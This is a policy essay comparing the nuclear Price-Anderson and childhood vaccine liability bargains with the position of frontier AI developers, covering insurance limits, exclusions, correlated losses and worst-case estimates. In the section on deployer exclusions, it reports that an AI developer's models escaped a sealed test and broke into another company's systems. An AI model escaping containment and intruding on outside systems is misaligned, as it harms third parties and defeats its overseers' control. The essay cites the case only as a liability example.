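# Do frontier AI developers face the conditions that produced the nuclear and vaccine liability bargains?

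## What were the nuclear and vaccine liability bargains?

A liability bargain is a deal in which the state limits an industry's exposure to lawsuits and the industry accepts safety duties, compensation duties or both. Two well-known examples, both still in force, are the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for nuclear power, and the US National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, for childhood vaccines. Writers on AI policy now consider them possible models for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) draws on nuclear and vaccine compensation to look for legal principles for compensating people harmed by AI systems. Whether the precedents fit depends on why Congress agreed to them and whether the same circumstances hold for AI companies.

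### How injury lawsuits work

In the United States, an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury for damages, meaning money. Most such claims rest on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which each state makes for itself. The injured person has to show that the defendant caused the harm, and a judge or jury decides what the harm is worth. Compensatory damages cover losses such as medical bills, missed earnings and pain. Punitive damages are added if the defendant behaved badly enough to deserve punishment.

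A defendant in a negligence case pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it can be liable even if it took that care. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court listed the three traditional grounds for product claims: defective manufacture, inadequate directions or warnings, and defective design.

Lawsuits compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful. Both effects weaken when a company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it might owe. A company worth $1 billion that causes $20 billion of harm can lose only $1 billion. Victims never receive the other $19 billion, and the prospect of owing it does not deter the company.

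Legislatures can change who pays for an accident in several ways. If an accident does $10 billion of harm and a liability cap is set at $2 billion, the defendants together owe at most $2 billion, and the victims bear the rest unless someone else pays. An indemnity leaves the victims' claims intact, but another party, here often the government, promises to pay the defendant's damages. Channeling directs every claim to one party, usually the operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. A safe harbor protects a firm from some or all liability if it has met stated requirements. A backstop is government money or guarantees for losses above what insurers and industry cover. Because tort law is mostly state law, Congress often also needs preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law.

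### The Price-Anderson Act of 1957

In *Public Law 85-256* (1957), Congress said it was limiting nuclear liability to "protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". The law made liability insurance a condition of a reactor licence, and the owner of a power reactor of 100,000 electrical kilowatts or more had to buy as much as private insurers would sell. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), puts that amount at $60 million. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors at the time, promised an indemnity of up to $500 million per accident on top of the insurance. Congress capped everyone's combined liability at the total, $560 million.

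Congress extended the indemnity beyond the reactor's owner to anyone else who might be liable, including the companies that designed the plant or supplied its parts. A victim could still sue a supplier, but the same insurance, indemnity and cap applied. This was close to channeling, because the money came from the operator's insurance and indemnity whoever was at fault. For the indemnity, operators paid only $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, so the owner of a reactor of 500,000 thermal kilowatts paid $15,000 a year for up to $500 million of cover.

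In return, operators accepted closer scrutiny. Congress set up an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review every application for a power reactor and report on it publicly, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The Commission had to hold a hearing on each application. After any accident likely to cost the government money, it also had to investigate the causes and publish what it found. These duties tightened a system that already applied to companies. Nobody may run a reactor without a federal licence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, and that rule dates from 1954. The main new burdens on operators in 1957 were the price of the insurance and some loss of privacy in licensing.

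Under a later addition to the bargain, reactor owners must waive most of their legal defenses after an accident with a severe radioactive release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). This resembles strict liability, because victims have to prove harm and its cause but not carelessness.

The larger change came with Public Law 94-197 (1975). By then insurers were offering $125 million and the government's share had shrunk to $435 million, according to a White House memo in the Ford Library. Congress decided to phase the government out. It created a second layer of cover, under which the owners of all large reactors pay a deferred premium after a serious accident at any one of them. Congress set the premium at $2 million to $5 million per reactor. Each new large reactor therefore increased private cover and reduced the government's share. The eightieth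 large reactor was licensed in November 1982. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, and $160 million of primary insurance brought private cover to the original $560 million. Arceneaux and colleagues write that federal indemnity for large operating reactors had effectively ended from that point. Reactors under 100 megawatts still have the older arrangement, with up to $500 million of government cover.

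The sums are now far larger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service give matching figures for what a single accident at a large reactor would draw on:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Secondary | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
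| Surcharge | The same owners, 5 percent more | About $0.75 billion |
| Above the cap | Congress decides; the law names no source of money | Open |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so a full payout would run into a seventh year. The authority to cover newly licensed reactors runs to the end of 2065, after Congress extended it by forty years in 2024.

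Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Damage could far exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims have an assured fund and would collect faster than through ordinary lawsuits. They can also point out that no accident has exhausted the primary layer, and that Three Mile Island, the worst in US history, cost insurers about $71 million. Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that the public has paid a negligible price. That is true of the payments so far, but sixty years without a catastrophe cannot show how much the promise to deal with one would cost.

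### The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986

Unlike a reactor, which might cause one enormous accident, a vaccine injures a very small share of the millions of people who receive it, one at a time. Manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981. By the mid-1980s they faced more than 200 a year, the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Bruesewitz*, and manufacturers were leaving the market. Families were unhappy too, because even a sound claim could be slow and costly to win.

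Congress moved most of these disputes out of the ordinary courts. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services rather than the manufacturer. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides the case. The government publishes a Vaccine Injury Table that lists the known injuries for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms should appear. If the petitioner's injury matches the Table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the petitioner has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. In either case, the petitioner does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective.

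Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, with a fixed $250,000 for a death and no punitive damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The program can pay the petitioner's lawyer even when the claim fails, if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The money comes from an excise tax on each dose. Congress first based the tax on each vaccine's risk, charging $4.44 for measles, mumps and rubella, 29 cents for polio, and 6 cents for diphtheria and tetanus, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents. The flat rate is simpler to run, but manufacturers no longer get a lower tax rate for selling a safer vaccine.

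In exchange for funding the program, manufacturers received strong protection in court. Nobody may sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000 without first going through the program. A petitioner who accepts an award gives up the right to sue over the same injury, while one who rejects the judgment may still sue, but on fewer grounds. The Act, which the Institute of Medicine reprinted in *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010), frees manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" if the vaccine carried proper warnings. It also gives a safe harbor to manufacturers that followed federal drug rules. Their warnings are presumed proper, and they owe no punitive damages unless they committed fraud, wrongfully withheld information or otherwise broke the law.

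For 25 years, it was unsettled how far the 1986 Act protected manufacturers. Hannah Bruesewitz began to have seizures within a day of a vaccination in 1992. After a special master rejected her petition, her parents sued the manufacturer in Pennsylvania for defective design, under both strict liability and negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–2 that the Act preempts all design claims over a vaccine's side effects. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called the manufacturers' protection the "quid pro quo" for the compensation program. The dissenters would have protected a manufacturer only if no feasible alternative design could have removed the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. On the majority's reading, regulators rather than juries have to press for safer designs.

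Congress requires doctors and clinics to record the manufacturer and lot number of each vaccine dose, and both they and the manufacturers must report listed injuries to the government. Manufacturers must also keep a history of every batch. If a safety test points to a substantial public health hazard, they must report it within 24 hours. Falsifying or hiding these records can bring a civil penalty of $100,000 or a year in prison. Congress also gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services the power to recall dangerous batches and a duty to promote safer vaccines.

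The program took its first petitions in 1988. By late 2025 it had decided about 25,000, found 48 percent of them compensable and paid $4.89 billion, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). Its trust fund held another $4.66 billion. More than 3,400 petitions were waiting, and the law allows only eight special masters to decide them. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, called the program corrupt, without offering evidence, and promised to overhaul it.

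An AI bargain could resemble either Act, depending on the harm. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, the claims would be separate and individually modest, like vaccine claims. If an AI system helped to disable a power grid, the result would be a correlated loss, meaning many losses at once from a single cause. Such losses are hard to insure because insurance depends on spreading risk, and nuclear accidents pose the same problem. Price-Anderson leaves the operator liable up to a ceiling, while the vaccine program has no overall ceiling and takes the manufacturer out of most cases. Lawmakers would also have to decide whom to protect, since harm may involve both the developer of a model and a deployer, a business that uses the model in its own products or operations.

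### The five conditions and the exit threat

Five circumstances help explain why Congress agreed to these terms: insurers refused to provide enough cover, the worst case had been quantified, the product had thin margins, the state had defined a public need for it, and a strong regulator oversaw it. Lawmakers had a reason to help if insurance was inadequate and lawsuits could end the supply of a product that the state wanted. An estimate of the harm let them decide how much help to give. A regulator let them ease the pressure of lawsuits without relying on companies to maintain safety voluntarily.

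Two cases cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary. Because both ended in a bargain, they don't show what Congress would have done had one condition been missing, or whether some other industry met all five and got nothing. They do suggest that if a condition shaped the terms of these deals, its absence removes one reason for Congress to offer similar terms again. Even then, an AI bargain could be good policy, and AI companies might win protection by another route. The conditions also held unevenly in 1957 and 1986, so a fair test for AI has to allow for that.

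In the nuclear case, insurers refused to cover only part of the risk. They formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to spread the risk among many firms, and sold a first layer of cover but not the rest. AI developers would meet this condition if insurers declined to cover harm to outsiders from frontier models, or offered only limits far below plausible losses at any premium. Expensive cover would not count as refusal, and neither would AI exclusions in other businesses' policies, as long as developers themselves could find insurance.

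A quantified worst case is an estimate of the largest plausible loss that can be used to set a cap or a fund. For reactors, Congress had a government accident study in 1957. Vaccine injuries happened one at a time, so Congress instead needed an estimate of each vaccine's risk that was good enough to set separate tax rates. A published dollar figure for AI would count if outsiders could check the method and the range were narrow enough to choose a cap from. Reliable rates of ordinary harm might be enough for a program on the vaccine model. Scenarios without probabilities or costs would not be enough for either kind of program.

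Thin margins mattered far more in the vaccine bargain than in the nuclear one. A manufacturer with other drugs to sell could sensibly drop a vaccine that earned little and attracted hundreds of lawsuits. Nuclear power had hardly any commercial earnings to protect in 1957, and the chance of ruin deterred investors. Frontier models would be thin-margin products in this sense if the liability a developer could reasonably expect exceeded what its models earn above the cost of supplying them. Losing money because of heavy spending on the next model is not enough by itself to meet that test.

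In both cases, the state defined a public need in law. Congress tied the 1957 Act to the general welfare and national defense. In 1986 it created a National Vaccine Program whose director had to ensure that vaccine production met the population's needs. States already required vaccinations for school. Tran doubts that AI has the same claim on public money, and asks what would justify underwriting private risk where a technology does not clearly produce a public good. A statute or funded program that committed the government to securing a supply of frontier models would meet this condition. Official enthusiasm for AI, or a wish to stay ahead of China, is weaker evidence, because a government can want an industry to grow without needing any particular product from it.

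Both industries had a regulator before they had a liability shield. Reactors needed licences, and by 1986 vaccines had gone through federal approval before sale for about four decades. The nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, was partly compromised because it also had the job of promoting nuclear power, but it could refuse a licence. The equivalent for AI would be an agency with staff able to judge the evidence and the legal power to demand information, set binding safety standards and stop a model's release. Voluntary testing would not be enough, because a company can withdraw from it.

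An exit threat is a warning that a firm will stop making a product or leave a market unless lawmakers reduce its liability. An industry uses this threat to turn the other circumstances into pressure on Congress. Reactor companies warned that they would not enter the nuclear business, and vaccine makers warned that they would stop making vaccines. An AI developer's threat would be credible if leaving cost the company less than the liability it wanted to avoid and the government could not readily get an equivalent model elsewhere.

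## Have insurers refused to cover frontier AI developers?

### What refusal meant for reactors and vaccines

Insurers covered nuclear reactors in the 1950s, up to a limit. Butler recalled in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959) that a $5 million liability policy was "a big deal" before Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. He guessed that all the world's insurers together would not have sold any customer more than $20 million in cover. Soon afterwards, companies interested in reactors began asking for $50 million to $100 million.

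The Atomic Energy Commission appointed leading insurers to a study group, which visited government installations and heard what the Commission knew about the hazard. The group concluded that only pools could raise the sums needed. In 1956 the industry formed two, one for shareholder-owned insurers and one for mutual insurers, which their customers own. By 1959 the shareholder-owned insurers were offering $46.5 million per reactor and the mutuals $13.5 million, together matching the $60 million Congress had heard about in its hearings.

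The 246 insurers in the pools agreed to insure reactors only through them. From 1958 insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary liability policies, so that one accident could not make the same insurer pay twice, through the pool and through other customers' policies. That made it safer for reinsurers, which insure insurers, to back the pools, and they supplied about 30 percent of the money.

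Insurers were glad to leave the risk above $60 million to the government. Butler wrote that they could not cope with the full hazard and had never opposed a federal indemnity on top of their own layer. Premiums were also small relative to the possible losses. In 1959 the shareholder-owned pool expected less than $1 million in premiums from all its customers, while one bad accident could cost it $46.5 million. American Nuclear Insurers similarly told the Senate in 2002 that losses could be catastrophic, that nobody could predict them credibly, and that there were few reactors to spread the risk and little premium to pay for it. Private insurers raised their limit slowly. When the Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson cap in 1978, Chief Justice Burger's opinion for the Court put the most they would then sell at $140 million.

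Insurers came much closer to outright refusal with the 1976 swine flu vaccine. President Gerald Ford had announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and the government asked four manufacturers for 200 million doses. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), Merck's insurer warned the company in April that it did not consider cover feasible at virtually any price. On June 25 the insurers' trade association told federal officials that no manufacturer would get liability insurance for the vaccine and that existing cover would end five days later. The manufacturers would not go without insurance even temporarily, so they kept the vaccine in bulk and put off bottling it.

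The insurers feared legal bills more than verdicts. Their contracts obliged them to defend the manufacturers even against baseless suits, and nobody could estimate how many suits 200 million doses would bring. One company president told Neustadt and Fineberg, "If the public was really endangered, the government should take the risk". In July, under pressure at congressional hearings, insurers proposed a pool, but it was extremely expensive and its sponsors could not find enough underwriters.

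In August, Congress conceded in the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* that it could get the vaccine only by protecting manufacturers against liability for anything but their own negligence. Injured people had to claim against the United States instead of the manufacturer, and the government could recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract. Insurers were willing to cover the remaining liability for $8.65 million. *The Swine Flu Program* (Ahart, 1977), testimony to a House subcommittee for Congress's audit office, reported that they might keep nearly all of that as profit. The dispute over liability had delayed the first deliveries from July to October, and by the time of the testimony people had filed claims against the government for more than $1.5 billion.

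Childhood vaccines are a less clear precedent than 1957, when insurers sold too little cover, or 1976, when they sold none until Congress had taken over most of the risk. Cover for childhood vaccine makers shrank in the mid-1980s as lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine multiplied, so it is hard to separate the insurers' reluctance from the suits that caused it.

### What AI developers can buy

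Frontier AI developers are closer to the reactor owners of 1957, because they can buy some insurance but not much. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collected the evidence in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. The Financial Times first reported that figure in October 2025, and CSIS was still using it in the second half of 2026. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry did not yet have enough capacity (the money insurers are willing to put at risk) for frontier model providers. A single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in established lines such as property insurance.

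In 1957, any owner of a large reactor could buy $60 million of insurance, worth roughly $700 million today. OpenAI has less than half that much cover. CSIS also overlooks the nuclear cover when it writes that insurers in 1957 would not cover nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay.

OpenAI's reported cover is also small compared with the potential losses. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that cover, to authors whose books it had pirated, and it is paying from its own funds. The settlement is an imperfect guide because it concerned how Anthropic obtained training data, not harm its models did to outsiders. A catastrophe would cost far more. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, estimates the direct damage at about $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic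 AI Risks*. AIUC has a commercial interest in large estimates, but even a loss one-tenth that size would be more than thirty times OpenAI's reported cover.

Specialist policies are smaller still. Armilla, which sells cover backed by the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million per customer for hallucinations, inaccuracies and other failures. AIUC offers up to $50 million, and its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The German reinsurer Munich Re offers narrower cover, which pays if a system does worse than a target accuracy or error rate agreed with the customer. In October 2024 the insurer AXA XL added cover for data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), for using material without the right permissions and for breaches of the EU's AI Act. It offers this only to companies that develop or run their own models.

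Some insurers refuse to cover frontier models at all. Mosaic covers some software with AI features but has declined to cover risks from large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Mosaic's head of cyber insurance for Europe called the technology "too much of a black box". But OpenAI found other insurers willing to sell it coverage, so the refusal is not market-wide.

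Developers meet the test set for this condition because the coverage limits available to them are low. There is no proof, however, that insurers would refuse to sell them more no matter the premium. Kalinich's remark suggests they would, but he is a broker describing the market, and nobody outside the negotiations knows what OpenAI asked for or what insurers would have charged for a second $300 million.

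### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

Most news about insurers retreating from AI concerns companies that deploy it. Insurers wrote most standard business policies before generative AI was common, so those policies neither mention nor exclude it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. If a company's chatbot causes a loss, its ordinary liability policy may well cover it.

Insurers are now preparing to remove that cover. The Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 1, 2026. W.R. Berkley drafted a broader version that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. By April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of the requests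 from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI, according to reporting that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions during 2026. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, one of the companies that filed, said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at the time, PYMNTS reported. The 80 percent figure therefore measures what insurers may do at the next renewal, not how many customers have lost cover.

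A chart adapted from Aon's work and reproduced by CSIS compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 offer cover, nine offer limited cover and 90 offer none. That count can make cover look scarcer than it is, because a business needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss. For example, an employer's employment policy can cover a discrimination claim over an AI hiring tool even if its cyber policy excludes it. Cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property also remains available. Some AI losses, however, do fall outside every policy.

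A deployer with such a gap gets little help from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover for customers. Under such terms, a hospital that pays $200,000 a year for a model and faces a $5 million injury claim could recover at most $200,000 from the developer.

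These contracts bind the customer but not the injured patient, who may still sue the developer directly. Insurance exclusions for deployers could increase claims against developers. If the hospital has neither insurance nor much money, the patient's lawyer has a stronger reason to pursue the company that built the model.

A developer's own insurance matters most when the developer runs the system itself, with no separate deployer, and the victim is an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the incident.

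### Why insurers find AI hard to cover

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses, two concern the market for cover, and two concern law and public policy. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI and found that it violates three of them under traditional insurance: maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry (the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does).

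| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Generative AI, according to the Geneva Association |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst loss is affordable | **Fails:** faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | Typical claims are predictable and bearable | **Fails:** misinformation or fines could be very costly |
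| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer can check the risk | **Fails:** insurers struggle to verify AI systems and their use |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can pay | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits that suit both sides | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
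| Public policy | Society accepts insurance of the risk | Harmful or biased content may make it less acceptable |
| Legality | The law is clear enough to write a policy | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

CSIS names the same three failures in the body of its paper, but its list of key judgments mistakenly gives loss frequency instead of average loss. The difference matters because a shortage of claims data tends to ease as claims arrive, whereas claims that are expensive and unpredictable may remain so.

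The scores come from an assessment that the Geneva Association describes as inherently subjective. That assessment covered business use of generative AI in general, from chatbots to medical diagnosis. A frontier developer might score worse on the largest possible loss, because its model runs in thousands of businesses, but better on information, because an insurer can examine one developer more easily than all of its customers. In line with that reasoning, AXA XL offers its cover to companies that run their own models but not to those that only use someone else's.

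To show how unpredictable the average loss is, CSIS lists C$812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a discount; $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, which fell for a deepfake of its executives; a $110 million defamation claim against Google; and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. These are four different risks, although CSIS attributes them all to the same failure, a system confidently generating false content. Arup was the victim of a fraud, Anthropic had pirated books, and the Google figure is what a plaintiff demanded, not what anyone paid. An insurer could price the four risks separately, as insurers already do with fire and theft.

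The maximum loss is a harder problem, because one model's fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million through AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year, and more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. Suppose instead that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, which has a 1 percent chance per year of failing for all of them at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It must be ready for a bill fifty times as large while collecting the same premiums.

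Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They single out the dependence of many businesses on a few models as the clearest new obstacle to insurance. Kalinich makes the same point, saying that insurers could bear a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*).

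Correlation explains the exclusions for deployers better than it explains the low limits for developers. An insurer that covers 1,000 deployers may have to pay up to 1,000 policy limits for the same fault. An insurer that sells OpenAI one $300 million policy risks only that one limit, however many people the model harms. Correlation restricts the developer's cover mainly because the same insurers and reinsurers may stand behind both kinds of policy. In the 1950s insurers solved that problem by excluding nuclear accidents from ordinary policies and concentrating their money in the reactor pools. They have begun to write AI exclusions but have not built an AI pool.

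The reactor insurers also knew more about what they were covering. The Atomic Energy Commission briefed them, and their pools later jointly inspected the reactors they insured. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier AI models, because developers restrict access to some of them and public tests have become too easy to show differences between models. CSIS quotes the broker as saying that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

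### Is the worry exaggerated?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect concern about AI insurance to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that several kinds of existing policy already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they predict that insurers will sell more policies that cover AI explicitly. Cyber insurance started very small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want courts and policymakers to consider each type of liability separately, so that trouble insuring one type does not cast doubt on the rest.

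Some of the industry's own figures suggest that a great deal of AI risk is already insured. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI risk is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI explicitly, according to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. In the same article, one in five insurance professionals say their customers have already had losses linked to AI. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for businesses in six countries, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for explicit cover of generative AI. Sellers are responding to this demand. Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's, says it can quote a price for a business that uses generative AI within an hour, according to Ross (2026). In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines.

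Insurers are, however, now getting permission to withdraw silent cover. They never priced it, and a few large claims could persuade them to use the exclusions they have filed. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow from niche policies in the late 1990s into a mainstream product, while businesses are adopting AI much faster. It also argues that a cyber breach usually stays within one organization, whereas a faulty model could harm thousands. This overstates the difference, because CSIS itself cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one software fault hit many companies at once, and cyber insurance survived it.

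A better objection for frontier developers is that a market worth $16.6 billion across all of American business does not show that a handful of AI companies could each buy several billion dollars of cover. Insurers prefer many similar customers, and there are very few frontier developers, just as there were very few reactors. Abraham and Sharkey could be right about deployers even if developers remained short of cover for decades. After more than sixty years of nuclear insurance, the private layer for a reactor is still only $500 million.

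Growth in the insurance market would not necessarily make AI safer, either. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should stop excluding AI and make good risk management a condition of cover, as in cyber insurance. But in a 2025 study summarized by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. If Congress wanted insurers to supervise AI developers, it would need to do more than enlarge the market.

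The law will also affect how much cover developers need. Many legal scholars favor strict liability for companies that sell AI, because the systems are opaque and victims would struggle to prove carelessness. These scholars assume that the companies' insurers would pay. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that this reasoning is biased because it neglects the insurance side. If strict liability increased what developers owed far beyond what insurers would cover, developers would have to pay the excess themselves.

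### Can a developer operate without insurance?

A large company can insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that it funds to cover its own losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive can have tax advantages and can pass some risk to reinsurers, but otherwise it only sets aside the parent's own money. If a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then loses a $2 billion lawsuit, the captive pays $500 million and the parent still owes $1.5 billion. Captives help a developer plan for losses, but they do not create the outside capacity that Kalinich found lacking.

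CSIS argues that, for many businesses, being unable to insure an activity effectively prohibits it. Its best example is oil shipping, where nearly all major ports turn away tankers without liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and Europe cut Iran's oil exports by denying such insurance to ships that carried its oil. AI developers have no comparable general duty to carry insurance. Their customers could require it, as businesses often do with suppliers, but they have few frontier models to choose from, and large customers say they accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier.

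Reactor owners had to buy only as much insurance as the market offered, so a shortage of cover could not by itself stop a plant from getting a licence. The shortage mattered because, as Butler noted at the time, companies would not risk their own assets above the insured amount. Swine flu vaccine manufacturers were equally unwilling in 1976, and the vaccine stayed in bulk. AI developers, by contrast, have kept releasing models with little insurance, and Anthropic is paying the authors' settlement itself.

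A legal duty to insure could change this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. If lawmakers required billions of dollars of cover, today's insurers could not supply it, and developers would have to find another guarantor or stop. If lawmakers copied Price-Anderson and required only what the market offers, a developer could comply by buying a few hundred million dollars of cover and carry on as before.

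## Can anyone put a number on the worst case?

A law that requires AI developers to carry insurance or caps their liability has to specify an amount. When Congress wrote the Price-Anderson Act, it had a government estimate of how much damage a reactor accident could do, but not of how likely one was.

### The reactor study of 1957

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for a study of major reactor accidents while the Price-Anderson bill was pending, and Brookhaven National Laboratory did the work. The AEC published it as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. The report assumes a typical power reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. The Brookhaven team placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost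 its coolant, the emergency cooling and containment both failed, and half of the radioactive core escaped into the air in the worst possible weather.

The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the worst-case toll at up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Fallout could contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, an area about the size of Montana.

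The $560 million cap was 8 percent of the property damage alone. Owners of ruined homes and farms would have collected at most eight cents on the dollar, and less once the injured and the families of the dead had claimed their share. The cap was the sum of the available insurance and the federal indemnity, not an estimate of the harm.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely such an accident was. Their guesses ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, puts the Commission's own view near one in a million and quotes its admission that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

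In 1964 and 1965 Brookhaven redid the study for the larger reactors then being planned, and the worst case grew to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. To put these figures in context, the Commission hired Planning Research Corporation to calculate the probability of a major accident. From limited operating data, the company concluded only that one was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The Commission's staff thought the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish the update.

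The first full calculation, the Reactor Safety Study, came out in 1975 and took nearly 60 experts and several million dollars. It estimated that nuclear plants were about 1,000 times less likely than other sources to cause comparably large property damage, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a figure to show the public. Critics attacked the data and the comparisons, and the commission rejected part of the study in 1979. That same year, the accident at Three Mile Island confirmed some of the study's warnings about weak points in reactors.

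When Congress struck the 1957 bargain, it had an estimate of how large the worst accident could be but no firm estimate of how likely it was. The size estimate was credible because a reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material, and engineers could calculate how far the wind might carry it. Even so, the estimate shifted as reactors grew and methods changed. By 1982, government simulations put the worst property damage from a single plant near New York City at around $300 billion.

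### Injury rates for vaccines and for ordinary AI failures

In the vaccine bargain, the disputed number was how often the whooping-cough vaccine caused brain injury, and scientists did not agree that it ever did. The best-known estimates came from Britain's National Childhood Encephalopathy Study. Miller and colleagues reported in 1981 that serious neurological illness followed about one dose in 110,000, and that damage lasting at least a year followed about one in 310,000. The second figure had a very wide margin of error.

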